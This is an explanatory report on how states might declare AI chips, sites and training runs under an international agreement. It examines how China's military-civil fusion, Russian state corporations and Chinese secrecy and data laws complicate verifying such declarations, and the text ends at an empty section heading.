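# Declaring AI compute in state-directed economies: military-civil fusion, secrecy and verification

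## What would a declaration of AI compute contain?

AI compute is the capacity of chips specialized for artificial intelligence. A declaration of AI compute would be a state's formal report, under an international agreement, of the chips it has, the sites that house them or the large computations that run on them. Under nuclear safeguards, a country already lists what it holds and inspectors check the list. Several groups of researchers have proposed declarations as the first step in an agreement to limit AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), who survey such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that declarations at entry would bring most existing chips under monitoring. As of October 2026, no international agreement requires states to declare their AI compute.

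The case for starting with hardware is that it is hard to hide and easy to count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, while leading AI models need large numbers of physical chips, which only a few companies can make. It is unclear how far this helps in a state-directed economy, where the state owns or steers the main firms, lenders and infrastructure operators. China is the most important case, and Russia and the Gulf monarchies raise versions of the same problem.

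### Chips, clusters and units

An AI chip is a processor built to do many of a neural network's arithmetic operations at once. The usual reference point is the H100, from the American company NVIDIA. A server typically holds eight H100s. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to work on one training run, the long computation that produces a model from data. A data center is a building that may hold several clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI development as large-scale when it uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months.

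Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second, but the figure means little without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 34 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. A footnote in the company's datasheet adds that the 8-bit figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic, and that the speed halves without it. heise online's news report *xAI has apparently completed the world's fastest supercomputer* puts a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 3.4 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) at 64 bits and 396 at 8 bits, which would be 198 without sparsity. A government could truthfully declare any of these three figures.

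Analysts get around this by converting everything into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given stock of chips in peak performance. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from the research institute Epoch AI, bases the conversion on 8-bit speed and gives a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The measure ignores memory and networking, which also affect how well a cluster trains models, but it lets analysts add up chips from different makers.

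A cluster's speed (in FLOP/s) is also different from the total number of operations in a training run (in FLOP). According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At their 16-bit peak without sparsity, 100,000 H100s perform about 10²⁰ operations per second, so they could complete such a run in about 28 hours. Real runs fall well short of peak, so a few days is more realistic. Limits on total training compute require a declaration of use as well as hardware, because the same cluster can stay under a limit or exceed it depending on how long it runs.

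Electricity comes in megawatts (MW), and converting it to chips takes some care. Take 100,000 H100s:

- NVIDIA gives a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts for its eight-chip server. The cluster needs 12,500 servers, which draw 127.5 MW, or about 130 MW.
- Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page on methods, starts from the chip. At 700 watts each, the chips draw 70 MW. Multiplying by 1.82 for the rest of the equipment gives 127 MW, and multiplying again by 1.14 for cooling and other losses gives 145 MW for the site.

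The two results for the servers agree because Epoch AI took its multiplier of 1.82 from the same NVIDIA server, so they are not independent. Other estimates for a whole site are higher. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimates more than 150 MW. In a later analysis of newer systems, Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 1.4 for cooling and losses at peak load, which would bring this site to 178 MW. A declaration in megawatts would have to specify whether it covers the servers or the whole site, and whether it gives average or peak load.

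A declaration would also have to name the chip, because newer chips can do more computation per watt. Epoch AI assumes that operations per watt grow by a factor of 1.26 a year. At that rate, a site could double its compute in three years by upgrading its chips, without expanding or drawing more power.

### Three kinds of entry

A state could declare its chips, its sites or its training runs. The invented entries below describe the same cluster in all three ways.

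| | Chips | Site | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Leasing company A | Provincial investment fund B | Leasing company A (chips) |
| Operator | Cloud company C | Cloud company C | Cloud company C |
| User | Customers of company C | Customers of company C | AI developer D |
| Location | Halls 1–4, site X | Coordinates of site X | Halls 1–4, site X |
| Chip type | H100 | H100 | H100 |
| Quantity | 100,000, with serial numbers | 100,000 chips; 127.5 MW for servers, 145 MW in all | 80,000 chips for 60 days; 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

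The table lists four parties, none of which is the government that would sign the declaration. The owner has title to the chips or the building, the operator runs the equipment, and the user decides what to compute. A rule about who may train which models applies to the user, but the user leaves the fewest physical traces because another customer can take over the same chips overnight.

The chip entry is the simplest to check. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a low-tech method in which inspectors visit the data center, count the chips against the state's own report, and leave cameras so that the chips can't be moved unnoticed. They prefer tracking chips to tracking data centers because new chips all pass through a narrow supply chain, while a covert data center may be hard to find and developers are getting better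 at spreading one training run across many sites.

Inspectors can visit a declared site, and satellites can photograph it. For training runs, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system of advance notice in which the developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the compute confirms the notice before granting access. Inspectors could then check that the declared number of operations does not exceed what the declared chips could perform in the declared time. The 80,000 H100s in the table could perform at most about 4.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, at 16 bits without sparsity. The declared run uses 39% of that, which is possible.

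States would disclose some of this information more readily than the rest. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, declarations of use would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code. Rivals would want to steal all of these, so Baker and colleagues want technology that lets a verifier test the material without taking a copy. They consider ownership and location much less sensitive, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, however, warns that even location and capacity could reveal strategic information. This concern seems stronger for a commercial site with a military customer, where the number of chips set aside for that customer may be secret.

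### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it reports is true, and complete if it reports everything it should. The distinction comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2013) says it has the right and the obligation to verify both correctness and completeness.

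Baker and colleagues adapted the idea to AI by dividing verification into checks on declared uses of compute and a search for undeclared ones. Each half contains two tasks:

- For declared uses, the verifier checks that the developer really ran the computation it declared, and then that this computation obeyed the rules.
- For undeclared uses, the verifier checks that nobody is running unreported work on declared clusters, and that no undeclared clusters exist.

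An honest declaration can reveal a violation, for example if a developer reports a run larger than the rules allow. A declaration can also list every site but omit some uses.

Unreported work on a known cluster is hard to rule out, but verifiers know where the cluster is, and its capacity limits how much work could go unreported. The 100,000 chips in the table offer 876 million chip-hours in a year, and the declared run uses 115 million of them. The operator has to account for the other 87%, whether as customer services, smaller jobs or idle time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a registry of what the chips did, verifiers test the registry, and the operator then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes one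 such test, in which some of the declared work is repeated and the results are compared.

Inspectors need access to only one building to check an entry in a declaration. But an undeclared cluster has no known address, so to show that nothing is missing, they would need grounds for confidence about every other building in the country, and in principle about buildings abroad. The IAEA's mandate covers nuclear activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. A compute declaration would need similar reach, because developers can rent capacity in other countries.

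Nuclear inspectors learned by experience to check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. According to an older article in the IAEA's bulletin, inspectors who received a state's first report traditionally began by verifying its correctness. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq. A chronology by the U.S. Department of Energy (2021) records that in 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards should cover completeness too. According to the bulletin article, inspectors cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state cooperates closely.

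The harder test, finding hidden compute, also limits how well the whole system can catch cheating. Suppose inspectors would catch a false entry nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only three times in ten. A government that wanted to cheat would hide a cluster, and its chance of being caught would be about three in ten, however good the inspections at declared sites. Baker and colleagues make this argument in general terms, but note that a cheat might instead combine small violations of several kinds. Koopmanschap and Barten argue similarly, from the physical side, that if nobody can find hidden facilities, verifiers can monitor only the compute that others choose to show them.

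A complete declaration is more feasible than it sounds, partly because it only has to cover clusters above a size threshold. Baker and colleagues are concerned with clusters of thousands of chips. The draft treaty, as Koopmanschap and Barten summarize it, would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, which is two servers drawing about 20 kilowatts. A state might manage to list every cluster of thousands of chips and still have no hope of listing every pair of servers. Much also depends on the size at which hiding a cluster becomes practical. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, when nobody is trying to hide, detection is reliable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

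Verifiers can also work from sales as well as buildings, adding up the chips that manufacturers produced and subtracting those that states declared. If they could also follow every new chip from the factory onward, they would need to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement began. That is a big condition, because it requires control over every factory that can make AI chips, including a state's own.

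### The case that such declarations cannot be checked

Pessimists argue that nobody can check a declaration of compute where the state, the army and firms overlap.

In a market economy, the bank that lent against the hardware, the utility that sold the power and the local office that issued the permit all keep their own records, which can expose a company that lies about its chips. Shareholders can also sue. In a state-directed economy, the state may own the bank and the utility, appoint the officials and punish employees who talk, so it can make these records match whatever it declared. The army may also use part of a commercial cluster, or have a commercial firm run one on its behalf, and then an accurate civilian list depends on military secrets. If inspectors ask to see the military part, the state will refuse, as most states would, and the refusal looks the same whether it protects an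 ordinary secret or 50,000 undeclared chips. Even an honest government could not prove that its declaration was true, so rivals would be foolish to limit their own AI development based on its word.

Baker and colleagues mention a partial answer from nuclear practice, where verifiers can presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is breaking the rules. But that presumption works best when refusals are rare, and a state with a believable military reason to refuse at dozens of sites would quickly weaken it.

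The thesis bundles together three claims:

1. The state may not know what compute it has.
2. The state may know, and lie.
3. Outsiders may be unable to tell a true declaration from a false one.

A government may not know how much compute its country has. A ministry can declare only what companies, provinces and the armed forces report to it, and each of them may have reasons to exaggerate, understate or keep quiet. Baker and colleagues suggest that a host government could usually spot a violation on its territory before international inspectors do, so its failure to report one may point to complicity. That inference is unfair to a government that didn't know about the violation. Inspectors can still check a declaration made in ignorance. If they find 5,000 chips missing from an honest but sloppy list, the check has worked, and the remedy is a better domestic registry.

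Verification exists to catch lying, which isn't unique to state-directed economies. Scher and Thiergart assume throughout that the cheater is a well-resourced state, and they ask readers to imagine the United States and China checking each other. The possibility of lying supports the thesis only if lying is easier, or harder to expose, where the state controls more of the economy.

So the argument depends mostly on the claim about outsiders, which should be tested by comparison with market economies, since they have blind spots too. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Analysts can trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them and can attribute another 1.12 million only to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners elsewhere. The gap outside China is three times as large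 in absolute terms, but more research would probably close part of it. It is less clear that the same effort would identify the companies that own the Chinese chips.

The three claims can also make each other worse. If a state's records are so poor that inspectors routinely find honest errors of several thousand chips, a deliberate omission of that size will look like another honest error.

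## How does military-civil fusion blur who owns and uses a cluster?

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, facilities, people and suppliers between its armed forces and its civilian economy. Under this policy, a single cluster can have a provincial government as its owner, a commercial company as its operator and an army laboratory among its users. A declaration could correctly name the owner and operator but omit the laboratory. It could also describe the work as "cloud services" or "scientific research", terms too vague to be called false.

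People who study military-civil fusion closely describe its reach as uneven, although American officials have sometimes spoken as if the law required every Chinese company to work for the army. There is little public evidence about AI clusters in particular.

### How the policy developed

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping began encouraging China's state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces military-civil fusion from that effort to Hu Jintao, who introduced the policy under its current name in 2007. Xi Jinping has since pushed for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to draw on the whole civilian economy.

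Xi elevated fusion to a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to oversee it. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief from the Center for a New American Security, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai count more than 35 state-backed investment funds since 2015, with planned funding of over $68.5 billion. They are wary of the funding figure because some funds seem not to spend everything they raise and may overstate how much they raised.

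McFaul and colleagues say that Beijing now uses the term "military-civil fusion" less in public, for reasons they cannot determine, while its goals for the defense sector have stayed the same. Chinese plans favor a vaguer phrase about integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities. Xi used it in his speech to the 2017 Party congress, and the Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan use it again. An analyst who searches company websites and local plans for the old term will probably miss arrangements that would once have carried it.

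### Military purchases

When the army buys computing from a private company, the entry for the *user* becomes doubtful. Much of the evidence comes from notices the PLA publishes, which researchers at CSET, Georgetown University's emerging technology center, have studied for several years. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* analyzed 343 AI-related equipment contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records.

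McFaul and colleagues, also at CSET, later used keyword searches and language models to identify 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 announcing the winners of AI-related contracts, and checked part of the results by hand. The notices named 1,560 winning organizations. The researchers examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts and found that 243 (72%) do not describe themselves as state-owned.

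Many of these suppliers probably own no large cluster, since McFaul and colleagues also count contracts for things like drones, virtual-reality equipment and logistics systems as AI-related. Their data leave out classified purchases, and some notices from early 2023 are missing. The 2,090 notices that list prices add up to only $535.5 million. If the PLA had spent it all on H100s, at roughly $30,000 each, it would have bought about 18,000, which is under 2% of the 1.12 million chips in China with no identified owner. Either the Chinese military uses little AI compute, or it gets most of it in ways that the notices don't show.

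Requests for chips and computing time are more direct evidence. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe two that bear on declarations:

- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research that used language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. That is exactly the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring.
- In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer cluster, from a supplier able to provide NVIDIA's V100 or A100 chips. If these are ordinary processor cores, that is about 1,140 cores running for a year, or perhaps a few dozen servers.

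Both are tiny next to a cluster for training a leading model. But when the army rents computing time, it receives no chips, and the cluster's owner and operator entries don't change when it becomes a customer. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they cannot say how much the PLA uses, and a request does not prove a delivery.

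The army can also buy through someone else. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 procurement records for WireScreen, a commercial data firm, and traced a network of 374 companies. He found that military buyers increasingly relied on intermediaries, shell firms and businesses that rent out compute. About 500 entries, apparently from the same records, show military units seeking NVIDIA hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. Costello also found American chips inside servers that the records presented as domestic, which would make the entry for chip type wrong as well.

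An operator in such a chain could honestly report a trading company as its customer without knowing that the army was behind it. American export officials face a similar problem when they license chip sales to China. Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that end use there is very difficult to verify, because buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits.

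CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* offers a likely reason why the PLA publishes so many procurement notices. It wants to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defense industry and has to tell them what it needs. Under an agreement, foreign governments could use these notices to look for undeclared military users, but the PLA might then stop publishing them.

### Subsidiaries, universities and telecom operators

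The *owner* entry in a declaration may not reveal that a cluster belongs to a Chinese defense conglomerate. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC) won 90 of the contracts in McFaul and colleagues' data, more than any other state-owned company. It has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, and a cluster belonging to one of them could be declared under a name that suggests no military parent. McFaul and colleagues assigned a subsidiary to its parent only where the subsidiary named the parent on its website, so they have probably missed some of these links.

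Selling a subsidiary doesn't necessarily cut the link either. The AI company iFlytek, which has been under U.S. trade restrictions since 2019, reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the people behind the new owners were iFlytek executives. iFlytek Digital later won 20 of the PLA contracts, the most of any company that reports no state ownership. A declaration that named only corporate parents would make the two companies look unrelated.

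It is usually clear who owns and operates a university's cluster, but less clear what the cluster is used for. A research group can train a civilian model and a military one on the same machines in the same week. McFaul and colleagues found 51 universities among the repeat winners of military contracts. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's register of Chinese universities' defense links rates 29 of the 51 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and it omits the other eight. A verifier who relied on a university's reputation would therefore miss some of the military work. However, a contract notice may not show where the winner will do its computing, and much of this work may need only a few servers.

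State telecom operators routinely rent space and computing to others, which again makes it unclear who is using a cluster. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by the research group C4ADS, draws on Xinjiang government documents to describe China Telecom Xinjiang, which operates at least four data centers in the region. The company holds contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organization under U.S. sanctions, and serves customers designated as military or intelligence agencies. The United States has also sanctioned its parent, China Telecom, but this has not stopped the business.

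This is good evidence that one state operator has both civilian and military customers. It is weaker evidence about AI clusters, because the military customers may not use those four buildings, or any AI chips. In its other case study, a surveillance system at a vocational school, C4ADS found that the contract specified chips too weak to fall under American export controls. A declaration that covered only clusters of thousands of high-end chips might not include such a system.

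### Party committees and legal duties

A declaration names an operator on the assumption that the operator decides who gets access. In China, the Party may also influence that decision. The CNAS brief describes Party committees inside technology companies and preferential financing for firms that serve Party goals. These make the *operator* entry less informative, since the named company may be following the Party's instructions.

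State shareholdings also blur the *owner* entry. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker that sells to the PLA, does not describe itself as state-owned, but McFaul and colleagues report that it received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi and that its founder came from a state-owned aircraft design institute. If a company like this owned a cluster, a government could equally defend listing the owner as private or listing the state as part owner.

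Chinese law also imposes a general duty to help the state, but analysts disagree about how much it requires. Small Wars Journal (2026) stresses Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organizations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work. It describes a common reading under which the state could compel firms to provide backdoor access. Lin (2026), in testimony to a U.S. congressional commission, finds duties of assistance in the National Security Law of 2015. Kania and Laskai examined the same group of laws and found their provisions vague and poorly suited to forcing companies into military projects. As of early 2021, they knew of no statute that compelled companies to take part in military-civil fusion, and a draft law on fusion had made little progress.

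The two readings differ less in what they mean for a declaration than they seem to. Kania and Laskai accept that the state can get a particular technology from a particular company if it wants it badly enough, with or without a statute. The state could therefore order the operator of a civilian cluster to make room for a military user a week after the declaration is filed, and secrecy law could stop the operator from reporting the change. The user and purpose entries would then be true only for the date on the form.

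### Counting military ties

Strider, a company that sells intelligence about this kind of risk, tried to count military ties across China's AI data centers in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a joint report with the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project. Strider identified 207 Chinese-owned data centers and 318 owners, operators and technology suppliers connected to them. These were 228 companies, 77 government bodies, and 13 universities or research institutes. Strider then added 602 parent companies, for a total of 856 organizations. (318 and 602 add up to 920, so presumably 64 organizations appear in both groups, but Strider doesn't explain this.) It found documented ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under U.S. restrictions at 88 of the 856, or about 10%.

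Strider defines a tie broadly. It found 59 organizations with ties to the PLA, but a company qualifies just by being on the PLA's register of suppliers. It also counted 53 organizations with ties to the defense industry, such as sales to an arms conglomerate, and 29 with ties to restricted organizations. Some organizations are in more than one group. These ties don't show that a military customer uses a given data center. Strider also relies partly on proprietary data, shares its sources only on request, and has a commercial interest in finding ties. Its count falls well short of supporting its claim that the PLA is a central beneficiary of the buildout.

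Still, 10% could be too low for the purposes of a declaration. Strider counted organizations rather than chips, and the 88 may include operators with a large share of the country's capacity. Open sources would also miss a classified customer.

The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, one of Strider's cases, opened in 2022 as a general-purpose center. Two state-owned companies and Huawei set it up with a total investment of about $1.5 billion. It also advertises "smart military" services, including drone development and a military database system, though Strider does not name a military customer there. A government could accurately declare the center's purpose as general AI computing, but an inspector would learn almost nothing from that declaration.

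### How far fusion has gone

Kania and Laskai wrote the CNAS brief to correct the idea that fusion was already complete. They see the policy as an attempt to fix a weak defense industry, and think Chinese leaders give it attention because progress is slow. They cite Chinese estimates that only 2% of private high-tech firms did defense work in 2019, up from less than 1% in 2010. State-owned arms makers protect their monopolies, licenses are hard to get, and companies with foreign investors cannot get the licenses they would need to participate fully.

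Companies also resist state demands. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it printed the data on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring program. Even state-owned companies do not always follow Party orders, and when they do, they often comply only in form.

Later work gives fusion more weight without refuting any of this. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, calls it a consequential part of Beijing's strategy for catching up with the United States, especially in newer fields such as AI. McFaul and colleagues found that 72% of repeat suppliers report no state ownership. This is compatible with the 2% figure, because a small fraction of a very large private sector can still make up most of the army's AI vendors. They also found that vendors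 without declared state ownership won 61% of the contracts they bid for, close to the 63% for state-owned companies, although the notices list only the three most competitive bidders. They do not know whether fusion policy caused these results.

A verifier would want to know what share of China's AI chips has a military user, but neither percentage measures that, and there seems to be no public estimate. The average high-tech firm can't afford a large cluster, so its habits matter less than those of the telecom operators, cloud companies and local governments that can.

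If the critics are right and nine in ten of the 207 data centers on Strider's list are purely civilian, about 20 would still have a military customer. If the declarations didn't reveal which ones, inspectors would have reason to doubt the user entry at all 207. In this respect, fusion at only some sites could be harder to deal with than complete fusion, under which inspectors could assume that every site had military users.

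Resistance from companies is evidence against the pessimists' view that the state can make every record match a false declaration. But it could also hinder a ministry that wanted to compile an honest declaration, because the ministry would depend on the same companies and some might send it something as unhelpful as Didi's printouts. Declarations of who uses a cluster can be doubtful outside China too, since the Pentagon also buys commercial cloud computing.

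### One data center with two tenants

In a hypothetical case, the provincial branch of a state telecom company runs a site with 20,000 H100s. An AI developer rents Hall 1. A small technology company rents Hall 2 and passes its access on to an army research institute.

| | Hall 1 | Hall 2, as declared | Hall 2, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Telecom company | Telecom company | Telecom company |
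| Operator | Provincial branch | Provincial branch | Provincial branch |
| User | AI developer | Technology company | Army research institute |
| Purpose | Training a commercial model | Cloud services | Simulating drone swarms |
| Chips | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

Inspectors will find 20,000 chips, as declared, along with the right owner, the right operator and a genuine rental contract with the technology company. The user entry is true if the agreement defines "user" as whoever signed the contract, but false if it means whoever decides what to compute.

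The branch may not know about the institute because the technology company never mentioned it, in which case the government repeats an honest error in its declaration. Or the branch may know, and the army has told it to keep quiet. The form and the contract look the same either way. Inspectors could ask the technology company who its customers are, but the company may have promised the army not to say.

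How much a hidden user matters depends on what the agreement limits. If it limits the number of chips, the country's total is correct whoever uses Hall 2. But a hidden user could break a limit on the size of training runs. At 40% of their 16-bit peak without sparsity, 4,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The institute could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the scale of the most powerful systems of 2024, in about 73 days, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take two years. A hidden user in a hall of this size is therefore a serious problem if the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a much smaller one if it is 10²⁶.

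Now suppose the army orders the branch to leave Hall 2 out of the declaration. The site has 500 more servers than declared, and at full load it draws 25.5 MW, while the declared chips would need only 20.4 MW. An inspector could find the extra servers by walking through the building, unless guards kept her out of the hall. At a known site, a lie about the number of servers is therefore easier to catch than a lie about who uses them, so the army would probably do better to rent Hall 2 through a front company than to hide it.

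The user can also change between reports. If the AI developer moves out in March and the technology company takes over Hall 1 as well, the institute could be using all 20,000 chips, while the owner, operator, location and number of chips stay as declared.

### Russia's state corporations

The problem is more concentrated in Russia, where a single state corporation can do both military and civilian work. A Russian state corporation has no shareholders, and the government creates it by a special federal law. Rosatom, which took this form in 2007, makes nuclear warheads and runs the country's nuclear power stations. One of its subsidiaries operates a data center beside the Kalinin nuclear plant, northwest of Moscow, and rents space there to outside customers. Rostec, another state corporation, controls hundreds of companies that make weapons, electronics and civilian goods.

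The owner entry for a Rosatom cluster would be easy to fill in and hard to dispute. But the operator and the user could also be parts of Rosatom, and the civilian side could lend computing time to the weapons side without a contract with an outside firm. Researchers can study the PLA's suppliers because the army has to buy from other organizations and advertises what it wants, whereas a transfer inside a state corporation need not produce any public notice. Russia has far fewer AI chips than China, so its total should be easier to estimate from outside, but a verifier would depend heavily on Rosatom's own records to determine the split between civilian and military use.

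## What do China's secrecy and data laws keep from outsiders?

Researchers learned much of what they know about military users of Chinese computing from records that Chinese agencies and companies published. Since 2021 China has passed or tightened several laws that let officials withhold such records and punish people who collect them. The main laws don't mention AI chips, and none of them plainly forbids a company to publish how many it owns. They rely on broad categories that officials can interpret later, so a data-center manager who gets a question from abroad often can't know whether it is legal to answer.

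China's secrecy and data laws deprive outside researchers of evidence they could use to test a declaration under a compute agreement. Inspectors who came to China under the agreement would also ask for information that Chinese companies may not lawfully hand over without government approval. The government can give that approval whenever it chooses, so the inspectors' problem is easier to fix than the researchers'.

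### State secrets and work secrets

China's legislature revised the State Secrets Law in February 2024, for the second time since 1988. The English version, LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines a state secret as a matter that has a vital bearing on national security and interests, that officials have identified by legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a given period. Article 13 lists the fields such matters can fall under, which include defense and diplomacy but also economic and social development, science and technology, and anything else the national secrecy administration decides to add. A province's total stock of AI chips could fit under several of these.

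Catalogs for each field list which matters are state secrets. They also give each matter's level of secrecy, how long it stays secret and who may know it, according to *国家秘密定密管理规定*, the classification rules of the National Administration of State Secrets Protection (国家保密局, 2025). The law requires agencies to publish the catalogs only "within the relevant scope", so outsiders may be unable to check whether chip counts are listed. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, decides what counts as a military secret. A civilian ministry compiling a declaration therefore could not release a military cluster's details on its own authority.

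NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) sets the old and new texts side by side. Four articles bear on a declaration:

- Article 36, which is new, deals with data that becomes secret when someone combines it. Each of 50 data centers might publish its own capacity, while the list of all 50 is a state secret. A national declaration is exactly this kind of list.
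- Article 37 covers giving secrets to foreigners, and now also to the offices that foreign organizations set up inside China. The 2010 text required approval from a central or provincial department and a signed confidentiality agreement. The new text only refers to "relevant state provisions".
- Article 40 closes military zones and other secret sites to outsiders unless the responsible department approves. It also calls for tighter secrecy in the area around sensitive military facilities.
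- Article 46 restricts the travel and new employment of people who leave secret posts, for a set period. Their duty to keep the secrets continues after that. An engineer who helped to build a military cluster could not lawfully describe it to an inspector.

The revision also introduced "work secrets" into the law. Under Article 64, these are matters that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The 2023 draft was slightly more specific, referring to harm to an agency's functions, national security or the public interest. The article covers information an agency obtains as well as information it produces. If a data center reports its power use to the local energy bureau, the bureau could treat its copy as a work secret, even though the company remains free to publish the figure.

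Commentators disagree about how much the provision on work secrets adds. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* points out that the term has no clear definition, and the law firm advises companies to adjust how they conduct due diligence. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* traces the idea to the Civil Servant Law of 2005 and reads the new article as a rule for government bodies that does not apply to businesses or the public. Even on that reading, work secrets are a problem for anyone checking a declaration, because government bodies hold the records a verifier would most like to compare with the declaration.

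The rules also limit secrecy. Article 4 requires agencies to disclose what other laws require them to disclose. The State Council (国务院, 2024), China's cabinet, issued implementing regulations that forbid agencies to classify anything the law requires them to publish. The 2025 classification rules direct officials to classify as little as possible, and precisely. Officials can be punished for classifying too much or too little if the consequences are serious.

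In practice the incentives probably favor secrecy, because a leak has an obvious victim and culprit, while few people will notice if an energy bureau doesn't publish a table. Provincial rules add to the pressure. In Henan, *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (河南省人民政府, 2025), in force since February 2026, makes the head of each agency responsible for secrecy and includes it in annual staff appraisals. Even township governments must assign someone to handle secrecy.

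### The Data Security Law

The Data Security Law took effect in September 2021. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, so a printed list of serial numbers counts. Under Article 36, the most important provision here, organizations and individuals in China "must not provide data stored within the mainland" to foreign judicial or law enforcement institutions without approval from the Chinese authorities (DigiChina's English translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021).

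The ban covers multinationals operating in China, according to Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021). Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, stresses that it applies to all data, no matter how sensitive or harmless. Citing Jones Day, he adds that the law doesn't specify what counts as a transfer to a foreign authority or how a company gets approval.

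In serious cases, regulators can fine a company that breaks Article 36 up to 5 million yuan, or about $700,000. A large cloud company could easily pay that, since it is the price of about 23 H100s at $30,000 each. But regulators can also revoke the company's license and fine the responsible employees up to 500,000 yuan each.

It is unclear whether an international inspectorate would count as a foreign law enforcement institution under Article 36. It would not be a court or a police force, and China would presumably be a member. Even if Article 36 did not apply, the rules on "important data" might. Regulators list such data by sector and region, and a company needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, the main internet regulator, before sending it abroad. Stricter rules apply to "core data", which concerns national security and what the law calls the lifelines of the national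 economy.

Cory reports that guidelines in force since April 2025 begin to define important data for industry and cover high-technology data on integrated circuits and electronic components. A chip designer's production figures could plausibly fall under them. A data centre operator's server count seems less likely to, but a regulator could decide retroactively that it does. Under rules from 2024, companies must identify their own important data, but they need not apply for an assessment unless a regulator has told them they hold some.

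Cory advises companies on trade policy and wants the United States to push back against Chinese data rules, which influences his reading. He also reports that the rules have loosened somewhat. The Cyberspace Administration says data can leave China freely unless it is personal or important. By June 2025, five free-trade zones had published lists of restricted data covering 17 sectors, and data not on the lists could leave freely. Cory doubts that these changes make much difference in practice.

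Two newer measures point toward tighter control:

- Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026. Cory reports that they raised the top fine to 10 million yuan and extended the law to any activity abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity. A foreign researcher who probed Chinese networks for signs of large clusters might now fall within its reach.
- Since August 2026, companies that process important data must assess their security risks every year and send the report to regulators. National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) explains that the police and the state security authorities also receive the reports, and that regulators can check them by spot inspection. Officials gave the introduction of AI model training as an example of a change that might call for an extra assessment.

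These reports cover data rather than chips, so they won't provide a compute registry. They give the Chinese government a clearer view of who is training models on sensitive data, but foreigners see no more than before. The government could use this information to make its declaration more accurate, and would have less excuse if the declaration were still inaccurate.

### Espionage, supply chains and audit papers

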